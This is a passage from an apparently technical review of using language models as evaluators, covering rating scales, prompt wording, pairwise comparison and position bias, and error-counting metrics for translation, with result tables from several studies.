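The length of the scale had little effect on LLM-Eval with Claude but a larger one with text-davinci-003. With a reference, the average correlation was 0.300 on a scale of 0 to 5 and 0.266 on a scale of 0 to 100. For replies based on Topical-Chat, the longer scale lowered the correlation for appropriateness from 0.300 to 0.124 but raised it for grammar from 0.212 to 0.305.

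*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested scale length more thoroughly. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All three scales allowed fractions, so only the range changed.

The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters give identical scores:

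ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

Here n is the number of items and k the number of raters. MS_I measures how much the items differ from one another, MS_R how much the raters' averages differ, and MS_E the disagreement that remains. Suppose people score three summaries 2, 3 and 4, and a model scores them 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's r is 1, because the order and spacing match. MS_I is 2, MS_R is 1.5 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. Unlike a correlation, the ICC therefore penalises a model that consistently scores too high.

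The table shows the ICC between the students' average score and the models' average score.

| Scale | All six benchmarks | SummEval | MT-Bench (open-ended questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale. Its lead over 0–100 is small, and with only 25 items per benchmark, the results for each benchmark are noisy. The evidence against 0–10 is stronger, but some of the drop in agreement between models and humans came from the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The models' agreement with the men's average also fell further than with the women's.

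They also converted each model's scores to a range of 0 to 1 and compared them across the three scales. If a longer scale only stretched the same judgements, the ICC would be close to 1. For SummEval it was 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.597 for Mistral 7B, so Mistral 7B rated some summaries differently when only the range of the scale changed.

### Wording and level of detail

Chiang and Lee tried two changes to the wording of their story questionnaire, one telling text-davinci-003 that it was a human worker hired to rate stories and the other asking it to explain its decision. The average ratings moved by up to about 0.23, and the human-written stories still scored higher under each version.

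The changes matter when comparing scores from different prompts. Human-written stories averaged 3.99 for likability with the original prompt. GPT-2's stories averaged 3.84 with the same prompt, but 3.98 when the rating model also had to explain its score. A researcher who used the original prompt for the human stories and the explanation prompt for GPT-2's would have found almost no difference between them.

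Rewording a rubric, which describes what each score means, can also change the scores even when the rubric's meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with an original rubric, the same rubric with its criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Scores generally shifted more with methods that put the raw rubric in the prompt than with methods that adjust the scores afterwards. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics.

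A more detailed prompt doesn't necessarily produce better ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared three levels of detail on eight datasets with 34 criteria. The generic prompt asked only for the quality of the response, the next one named the criterion, and the full one defined it and described each mark. Each item's rating was the average of 20 answers. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

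| Model | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo got nearly all of its gain from the criterion's name alone, while the two smallest models needed the full rubric. The rubric also raised the average correlation more on TheNextChapter, a set of short stories (from 0.273 to 0.340), than on SummEval (from 0.369 to 0.376). A strong model probably has a good idea of what "fluency" means in a summary, but "logicality" in a story is less obvious.

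### Criteria drafted from human ratings

AutoCalibrate, the metric that uses GPT-4 to write its own criteria, works in three stages:

1. **Drafting.** GPT-4 sees a few texts with expert ratings and infers the criteria behind them. Repeating this with different random examples gives a pool of drafts.
2. **Selecting and refining.** GPT-4 rates the expert-rated texts under each draft, and the drafts that agree best with the experts stay in the pool. GPT-4 then revises these drafts after seeing the texts on which its ratings and the experts' differed most.
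3. **Applying.** The criteria with the highest correlation go into the final prompt, and GPT-4 rates each text with one call.

Liu, Yang and colleagues compared this with GPT-4 using the same prompt without criteria. The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings.

| Data | No criteria | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| NEWSROOM summaries | 0.578 | 0.638 |
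| Data-to-text (SFRES and SFHOT) | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Factual consistency (QAGS) | 0.643 | 0.703 |

On SummEval, AutoCalibrate is only 0.006 ahead of G-Eval's corrected average. It needs one call per rating instead of G-Eval's 20, but it learns from human ratings, while G-Eval does not. On QAGS, its lead over G-Eval is larger, 0.703 to 0.611.

Liu, Yang and colleagues also tested AutoCalibrate without the refinement step on ten combinations of dataset and aspect, leaving out SummEval. The average correlation was 0.498 without criteria, 0.531 without refinement and 0.549 with the full method, so drafting and selecting criteria gave about two-thirds of the gain. In one case, refinement added that a fluent summary should not be a list of bullet points, which is closer to a preference of those raters than to the usual meaning of fluency.

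These gains seem to conflict with the finding by Murugadoss and colleagues that a full rubric did almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo. The results may differ because Murugadoss and colleagues copied the guidelines written for human annotators, while AutoCalibrate keeps whichever criteria reproduce the ratings best. AutoCalibrate's criteria varied from about 60 to 600 words, and general descriptions of good and bad texts worked as well as separate descriptions for each score, so the gain probably comes more from selecting the criteria than from making them detailed.

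*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) extends the idea to tasks for which nobody has decided which aspects matter. The system generates 17 candidate metrics, most of them prompts that rate a single criterion, and adds the most suitable of 48 existing metrics. A regression then weights the candidates by how well they predict human feedback, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up. About 80 examples of feedback are enough.

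The baseline was a model that received the original instructions for human raters. With Qwen3-32B, Kendall's τ rose above the baseline on all five tasks, for example from 0.272 to 0.382 for product descriptions and from 0.276 to 0.365 for travel plans. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose on four tasks but fell from 0.199 to −0.034 for travel plans. The travel plan dataset has only 72 examples, and the margins of error are wide. Fitting weights to so few ratings can evidently make the metric worse than a plain prompt.

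### GEMBA prompts with newer models

Two more recent studies tested GEMBA's reference-free 0–100 prompt on languages with few resources for automatic evaluation. In *When LLMs Struggle*, Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025) used four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight language pairs, including English–Tamil and Nepali–English. They also wrote a longer prompt, based on annotation guidelines, that describes five score bands.

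The longer prompt helped the best model, OpenChat 3.5, on five of the eight pairs, but its average rank correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. With Gemma 7B the average fell from 0.18 to 0.03. CometKiwi, a smaller model trained on human scores for these languages, averaged 0.64. The study shows that a GEMBA prompt is a poor substitute for a trained metric when the model is small, but not how well large models handle these languages.

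*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested much stronger models on Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 3,000 English translations by other models, and Metzger averaged the three scores. Metzger measured success by AUC, the probability that a translation with a major error gets a worse score than one without.

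The AUC was 0.970, but the same three models had also labelled which translations contained major errors, using a human translation as a reference, so the result could partly reflect agreement between the models' scores and their own labels. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations by hand, and the AUC against these labels was 0.924. The 50 translations with the lowest scores contained 43 of the 91 major errors. The hand labels provide a better test, although they rely on one person's judgement and the sample deliberately included many difficult cases.

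The scores still crowded near the top of the scale, much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Translations that the panel considered valid averaged 95.2, those with minor errors 87.0 and those with major errors 69.3. The order is right, but a fixed pass mark would be hard to choose because the averages for valid translations and those with minor errors are only about eight points apart.

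## Choosing between two texts: pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, the model only has to decide which of two texts is better, so it doesn't need to apply a rating scale. The prompt contains the source, the two texts and a question about one aspect, and the model answers A, B or, if the prompt allows it, "tie". For example, *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) uses the question "Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B?" and changes only the adjective for other aspects.

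The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a theory of pairwise comparison in 1927, and examiners have used the method to mark exam candidates. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) attributes its appeal to giving the judge a real text to compare against, whereas someone giving a rating must imagine a text at each level of the scale.

### From choices to a ranking

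Suppose a model compares four summaries of one article, two at a time, with each pair in both orders. That takes 12 calls, and each summary appears in six of them. The results below are invented.

| Summary | Wins against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

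Sorting by win rate gives the ranking A, C, B, D. If a pair has one win each, as A and C do, the model changed its choice when the order of the two texts changed.

Win rates can mislead when texts have been compared with different opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each text a strength s, assuming that text i beats text j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), and finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose the LLM compares only A with B, B with C, and C with D, four times each, and the first of each pair wins three times out of four. B and C then have the same win rate, 0.50, although B usually beat C. The Bradley–Terry strengths are in the ratio 27 : 9 : 3 : 1, which puts B ahead. They also imply that A would beat D 96% of the time, although the two were never compared. When every pair of texts has been compared equally often, both methods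 give the same order.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair of n texts takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n − 1) if the model sees both orders. For SummEval's 16 summaries per article, that is 120 or 240 calls per aspect. Covering all 100 articles and four aspects in both orders would take 96,000 calls, compared with 6,400 for one rating per summary and aspect. That is still fewer than the 128,000 answers that G-Eval samples from GPT-4. But comparing 100 texts in both orders takes 9,900 calls per aspect, and using several judging models, as *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) does, multiplies that by the number of models.

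Most of the model calls needed to compare every pair of texts add little accuracy. Liusie and colleagues measured how often FlanT5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, ordered two summaries the same way as human coherence ratings. It did so 68.0% of the time when it compared only those two summaries, and 70.9% when it ranked them by their win rates against all 16.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, cut the number of calls by treating evaluation as sorting. Their method, PairS, uses merge sort, which needs at most 49 comparisons to rank 16 texts. A second version keeps several candidate rankings when the model is unsure of a choice. On SummEval's coherence ratings, the basic version needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to reach a similar correlation.

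Sorting assumes that choices are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that Llama 3 8B violated this assumption in 10.8% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 7.6%, on a public set of chatbot responses.

### Position bias and FairEval

A model's choice can depend on which text comes first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this on 80 questions in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, which introduced FairEval. GPT-4 and ChatGPT compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with answers from ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. The prompt told the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 and not to let the order affect its judgement. The answer with the higher score won.

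| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | When second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 favoured the answer shown first, and ChatGPT the one shown second. With ChatGPT as the judge, changing the order could make Vicuna look far better or far worse than ChatGPT. GPT-4's verdicts were most likely to change with the order when its two scores were within a point of each other, and were fairly stable when the scores differed by three or more. *Judging the Judges* (2025) also found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality and only weakly on length, and that it varies across judges and tasks.

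Wang, Li and colleagues proposed three remedies:

1. **Several explanations.** The judge explains its evaluation before it gives the scores. It does this three times, with sampling, and the program averages the scores.
2. **Both orders.** The judge repeats the process with the answers swapped, and the program averages all six scores for each answer.
3. **Human help.** The six runs give six verdicts of win, tie or loss. The program measures how mixed they are by their entropy, which is 0 when all six agree. People then judge the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts.

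The table shows how often each method matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on Vicuna against ChatGPT.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then an explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| One explanation, then scores | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Three explanations | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Six explanations, one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |
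| The same, with human help on 20% | 73.8% | 71.3% |

Splitting six samples between the two orders was slightly better than taking all six in one order. The gain from human help is harder to interpret, because the human verdicts on the 16 selected questions seem to be the same majority verdicts that serve as the standard, which would make those answers correct by construction. In that case, human help on 16 random questions would have corrected about six of GPT-4's errors. Help on the 16 questions selected by entropy corrected nine, so the entropy measure did find harder questions. Individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, but each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority.

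Asking ChatGPT to choose directly between "Assistant 1", "Assistant 2" and "Same" reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 82.5% to 50.0%. Accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.2% with the plain prompt and from 58.7% to 60.3% with three explanations in each order.

Comparing two texts in both orders loses information if one keeps only the choices and not the probabilities. Suppose a model gives summary A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first, and gives summary B 0.55 when B comes first. Each summary wins once, so the result is a tie. But A's average probability is (0.70 + 0.45)/2, or 0.575, so the model leans towards A. Liusie and colleagues correct for position bias by moving the cut-off for choosing the first text away from 0.5 until each position wins half of the comparisons. With a cut-off of 0.6, A would win in both orders.

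This correction helped most where the bias was large. FlanT5-11B favoured the second summary, and the correction raised its accuracy on consistency from 70.3% to 76.7%. The bias also depends on the prompt's wording. For consistency, Llama 2 7B chose the first summary 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% with another that differed by only a few words.

### An explicit score, an implicit score and a choice

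Chen and colleagues compared three protocols on the same texts. The explicit score is a rating from 0 to 100 that ChatGPT writes. The pairwise protocol has ChatGPT choose between two texts, with a third option for texts that are equally good. The implicit score comes from a yes-or-no question, such as whether a story is well written and consistent with its opening. It is the model's confidence in "yes":

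implicit score = max(p(yes), 1 − p(no))

OpenAI returned only the five most probable tokens, so "yes" could be missing. If it is missing and "no" has a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3. GPTScore uses a similar question for dialogue. OpenAI did not provide ChatGPT's probabilities, so the implicit score used text-davinci-003, and only the explicit score and the pairwise choice share a backbone.

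Chen and colleagues used 20 articles from SummEval, along with stories, paraphrases and conversations, and sampled 200 pairs from each dataset. For both scores, the higher-scoring text counts as the chosen one. The table gives Kendall's τ-b with the human order when ChatGPT always takes its most probable next token.

| Protocol | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Stories | Paraphrases |
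|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit score | 0.437 | 0.328 | 0.168 | 0.525 | 0.362 | 0.312 |
| Implicit score | 0.469 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.291 | 0.332 | 0.286 |
| Pairwise choice | 0.345 | 0.220 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the explicit score is the most reliable and that direct comparison is weaker. With 200 pairs, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the small gaps are weak evidence, but the gaps on relevance and stories are more convincing. The implicit score did best on story pairs with close human ratings, where its τ-b was 0.279 against 0.168 for the explicit score. They attribute this to its decimals, which can separate texts that get the same whole number.

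The researchers tried other prompts to find out why pairwise choice worked poorly. When ChatGPT reasoned before choosing, it often judged both stories equally poor and chose a tie more often, but its agreement with people didn't improve. Asking which story was worse didn't simply reverse its answers. The researchers suggest that the stories were too poor for ChatGPT to choose between them consistently.

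### Where comparison did better

Liusie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with models of up to 13 billion parameters. They compared every pair of SummEval summaries in both orders and ranked them by win rate. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four aspects.

| Backbone | Rating from 1 to 10 | G-Eval | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
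| FlanT5-11B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The plain rating was a weak baseline. It was a single short answer sampled at a temperature of 1, which made it noisy and coarse, while each summary's win rate came from 30 comparisons. G-Eval's weighted average closed the gap for Llama 2 7B and most of it for Llama 2 13B. GPTScore, which uses text probability, was also competitive. It averaged 0.42 on both FlanT5 models, slightly below pairwise comparison on the smaller model and above it on the larger, and it needs 16 passes per article, compared with 240 for pairwise comparison.

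Comparison also has an advantage with larger models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested PairS on SummEval, the NEWSROOM summaries and the HANNA stories. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the aspects of each dataset, with G-Eval listed before PairS.

| Backbone | SummEval | NEWSROOM | HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.33, 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.16, 0.23 | 0.02, 0.38 | 0.28, 0.22 |
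| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.54 | 0.28, 0.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47, 0.52 | 0.57, 0.63 | 0.35, 0.43 |

Both GPT models did better with comparison on all three datasets. The two small models did better with it on NEWSROOM, whose summaries are easy to tell apart, but worse on HANNA. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble processing two long stories in one prompt, or that they tend to choose the longer one.

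They argue that comparison helps because models and people apply different standards when they rate. They adjusted the models' ratings to match the overall distribution of human scores, and the average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on HANNA but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. The mismatch therefore involved more than a tendency to give marks that are too high or too low.

### Why the results clash

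The backbone explains some of the disagreement. Liusie and colleagues' models could barely rate texts, so it was easy for comparison to do better, whereas ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues' judge, already rated them well. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of ChatGPT, did better with comparison in PairS, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

Another difference is that Chen and colleagues tested single choices, while the other two studies tested rankings built from many choices, in which errors partly cancel. The rise from 68.0% to 70.9% for FlanT5-3B suggests that this cancellation has a modest effect, equivalent to about 0.06 in τ. ChatGPT's deficit was larger, at 0.185 on relevance and 0.165 on stories.

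Position bias may better explain Chen and colleagues' result. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and Wang, Li and colleagues found that half of that model's direct choices changed when the texts were swapped. Chen and colleagues don't mention repeating comparisons in the opposite order. If their choices were as unstable, about half would have depended more on the position of the texts than on their quality. Liusie and colleagues used both orders, and PairS used the probability of each choice, which keeps some information about close cases. Rerunning Chen and colleagues' test with both orders would show whether position bias was the cause.

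On SummEval, PairS matched or beat G-Eval on coherence, fluency and relevance with all four backbones. On consistency it did worse with Mistral 7B (0.30 against 0.39) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.45 against 0.47). Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that 86.7% of the summaries have a human consistency score of 5. In about 75% of random pairs, both summaries would therefore have a 5, and a model that must choose between them can only do so arbitrarily.

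### Does comparison amplify bias?

Comparison can also increase a judge's bias toward style. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT models on 358 ordinary pairs, in which one response was better, and 319 adversarial pairs, in which one response followed the instruction and the other looked better but did not follow it. The table shows how often each protocol picked the right response, with ratings calculated using G-Eval's weighted average.

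| Judge | Ordinary pairs, rating | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, rating | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise comparison did better than scoring each text separately on every ordinary set, but worse on every adversarial one. Both gaps were much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the choice of protocol matters less with a stronger judge. Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong choices, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the flaw in the response before choosing it.

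PrePair has the judge analyse each response separately and then compare the two using both analyses. On adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, PrePair lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 67.9% to 65.3%. The separate analyses require extra calls, though one can reuse them when a text appears in several comparisons.

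Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly. They recorded which of two responses each of four open models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on ratings from 1 to 7. They also took responses that broke one or two formatting instructions and made them more assertive. This made pairwise comparison much less accurate but hardly changed the accuracy of rating.

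Part of this robustness comes from how coarse the ratings are. On pairs of responses that followed every instruction equally well, the ratings were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, while models comparing the two responses directly chose a tie in only 2% to 7%. Coarse ratings are less affected by irrelevant differences, but they can also miss ones that matter. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five models judged 403 pairs of responses, one of which used a person's history appropriately. Ratings from 1 to 5 put the right response ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and put the wrong one ahead in about 1%. Splitting the ties at random would bring the ratings to about 81% correct. Direct comparison was right 89.0% of the time, and the choice stayed the same in 90.5% of pairs when the order of the responses changed.

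A more recent result favours ratings. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had 12 open models judge replies to hateful posts. They turned each model's ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as ties, and compared these with the model's direct choices. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the coherence of replies to the same post, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.35 with converted ratings and 0.25 with direct choices. Mixtral 8×7B with worked examples scored 0.34 and 0.07.

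These are selected cases, and the standard may favour rating over comparison, because Alali and colleagues derived the correct choices from experts' ratings of individual replies. Half of the coherence pairs were ties, which models seldom choose when they compare. Two models agreed with each other on coherence at κ = 0.76, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts, so agreement between several comparing models is weak evidence that they are right.

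### Aspects that need an absolute answer

Pairwise comparison suits aspects that come in degrees, such as coherence and relevance, where people can often say that one text is better without saying how good it is. It suits faithfulness less well, because a summary either contains an unsupported claim or doesn't. If both summaries contain unsupported claims, a comparison can identify the less bad one but can't show that neither is fit to publish. If both are faithful, the only right answer is a tie.

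When human scores for two SummEval summaries differed, FlanT5-3B chose the better summary 82% of the time for consistency, against 67% to 69% for the other three aspects. But pairwise comparison is less useful for consistency because most pairs don't differ in it. Tripathi and colleagues recommend ratings instead for correctness and instruction following, which are similar to consistency.

Lawrence and colleagues proposed a way to get a score for a single text out of comparisons. For each article and aspect, a model writes the worst and best summaries it can, then three of intermediate quality, which gives a ladder of five examples. It compares the summary under evaluation with each example and answers "Better", "Worse" or "Similar". The score uses the probabilities of these answers:

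score = Σᵢ i × (p(Better | i) − p(Worse | i))

Here i runs from 1, the worst example, to 5, the best. A summary that is certainly better than the first two examples, similar to the third and worse than the last two scores 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6. Scores range from −15 to 15. The formula gives the most weight to the comparison with the best example, so failing to beat the worst example lowers the score only slightly.

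The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings on three datasets, with the method's own results last.

| Backbone and dataset | G-Eval | PairS | Comparison with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SummEval | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, Topical-Chat | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, HANNA | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, SummEval | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, Topical-Chat | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
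| Llama 3 8B, HANNA | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The method matched or beat G-Eval in every row and lost to PairS only on dialogue. For 16 summaries of one article, it takes 80 comparisons and five generated examples per aspect, about a third of the calls needed to compare every pair in both orders. It depends on access to token probabilities. In an ablation on SummEval, the correlation was 0.374 with probabilities, 0.094 with a single sampled answer and 0.364 with 1,000 sampled answers.

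Lawrence and colleagues wanted scores that work with a fixed threshold, for instance to filter out bad summaries. Their tests only rank competing texts for the same source, so they don't show whether the scores can do this. The model also writes a new set of graded examples for each article, which could shift the scale from one article to the next.

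## Error lists, separate facts and groups of evaluators

In rating and pairwise comparison, the model gives one overall verdict. Other protocols split the judgement into parts and leave some of the scoring to a program. The model may list a translation's errors or check a text one claim at a time, or several evaluators may judge the same text.

### Counting the errors in a translation

EAPrompt imitates MQM, the error-marking scheme of WMT's human annotators. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, split the work into two calls. In the first, the model sees the source, the translation, a reference if there is one, and a worked example for that language pair, and lists the major and minor errors. In the second, it returns only the number of each. A program then calculates

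score = −(w × major errors) − minor errors

where w is the weight of a major error.

Lu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese question about an order's status, which one system translated as "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" Human annotators marked "Please ask" as a major mistranslation and "situation" as a minor error of style. The weight on major errors, w, is 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives a score of −(6 × 1) − 1 = −7, and 10 for Llama 2 and Mixtral, which gives −11. WMT's human annotators generally take off 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, which gives −6. A translation with no errors scores 0.

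The weight sets how many minor errors equal a major one. A translation with four minor errors scores −4, which is higher than the example above when w is 6 but lower when w is 2. Lu and colleagues chose the weight that worked best for each model, apparently on the test data. This can't have inflated their results much, since accuracy dropped sharply only when w was below 3 and hardly changed once w reached 5.

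*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) reduced the procedure to one call without a reference. The prompt names the error categories, such as omission, grammar and terminology, and adds a third level of severity. A critical error prevents the reader from understanding the text, a major one disrupts the flow but leaves the meaning clear, and a minor one does neither. The scores in the table use weights of 25, 5 and 1 for these levels. The prompt also contains the same three annotated translations for every language pair, so a new language needs no new examples.

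| Example in the prompt | Critical | Major | Minor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, customer service | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| English–Czech, news | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Chinese–English, business listings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 51 |

If the model labeled one of the critical errors in the Chinese–English example as major, the penalty would fall from 51 to 31. The severity label can therefore matter more than whether the model finds every error. The penalty also grows with length, as GPTScore's sum of log probabilities does. A paragraph twice as long with the same error rate loses twice as many points. This has little effect on comparisons between translations of the same source, but it distorts comparisons between sources.

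### What the list added to a single rating

Lu and colleagues compared EAPrompt with GEMBA's 0–100 rating on the 2022 WMT data, using the same backbones and references. In the table, "systems" is the share of pairs of translation systems that the metric ranked in the same order as human raters did. "Single translations" is a similar share for competing translations of the same sentence, adjusted for ties and averaged here over the three language pairs.

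| Backbone | Systems, rating | Systems, error list | Single translations, rating | Single translations, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.1% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 52.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 69.7% | 84.0% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

The list helped most with the models that were worst at rating. For single Chinese–English translations, Llama 2's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.02 with the human scores, while its error counts had a correlation of 0.39. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.42. With GPT-4, which Lu and colleagues tried on only 600 translations, Kendall's τ rose from 0.449 to 0.460. On single translations, no prompted version matched the trained metric MetricX XXL, which averaged 58.5%.

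Much of EAPrompt's benefit depended on having the model list the errors first. When a single prompt asked for both the errors and the counts, system-level accuracy was 60.2% for Mixtral and 56.9% for Llama 2, well below a plain rating. Lu and colleagues suggest that separate calls let the model concentrate on one task. But the combined prompt also told the model to output only two numbers, so it may have skipped the list. The second call was nearly unnecessary, since a program that counted the numbered items in the model's list came within 1.2 percentage points of its system-level accuracy for all three models.

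GEMBA-MQM gained less. On the same 2022 data, GPT-4 ordered 89.4% of system pairs correctly with error lists and 87.6% with its basic 0–100 rating without a reference. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 86.5% with the list and 86.9% with the rating. Of the 274 pairs, the list therefore got five more right than the rating with GPT-4 and one fewer with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the 2023 WMT data, which the organisers kept hidden until after the competition, GEMBA-MQM ordered 96.5% of system pairs correctly, more than any other entry. The best trained metric reached 95.2%, but it scored higher than GEMBA-MQM on a combined measure that also covered single translations.

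One line of the prompt made a larger difference than the change from ratings to error lists. An early version of GEMBA-MQM included the category "locale convention", for errors in the format of dates, currencies and the like. GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it reported in this category, and it once flagged a correct translation for mentioning euros in a text from the Czech Republic. After Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.0% on Microsoft's internal Czech and German data but fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on the 2022 WMT data. About half of the locale errors moved to other categories, and the rest disappeared.

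FACET, an entry in the 2026 WMT evaluation task, divides the error list further, according to what the model needs to see. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, run GPT-4.1 mini three times:

- **Accuracy.** The model reads the source and the translation and looks for changes in meaning.
- **Fluency.** It reads only the translation, so that it judges the language and not the meaning.
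- **Consistency.** It reads the whole translated document and looks for names and terms that change from one passage to another.

Each error has a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is minus the total, so errors of 2, 1 and 3 give −6. The false alarms resembled the locale errors. In the consistency pass, the model often mistook ordinary grammatical endings for a change of name, and Kim and colleagues now discard that pass's mildest errors. The pass changed 10.1% of the scores but left the overall ranking of systems unchanged. Kim and colleagues didn't yet have human scores, so they couldn't tell whether the changed scores were better. They attribute the small effect to the model's difficulty tracking names across a long document.

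### Checking a text claim by claim

An error list does not show whether the model checked the parts it did not flag. FActScore avoids this problem by splitting a long text into short claims and checking each one against a knowledge source, such as an encyclopaedia. It reports the share of claims that the source supports.

Take an invented biography: "Karen Holm was born in Aarhus in 1921, studied in Copenhagen, designed a bridge in Vejle and died in 1987."

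| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Holm was born in Aarhus | Yes |
| Holm was born in 1921 | Yes |
| Holm studied in Copenhagen | Yes |
| Holm designed a bridge in Vejle | No, the bridge is in Odense |
| Holm died in 1987 | Yes |

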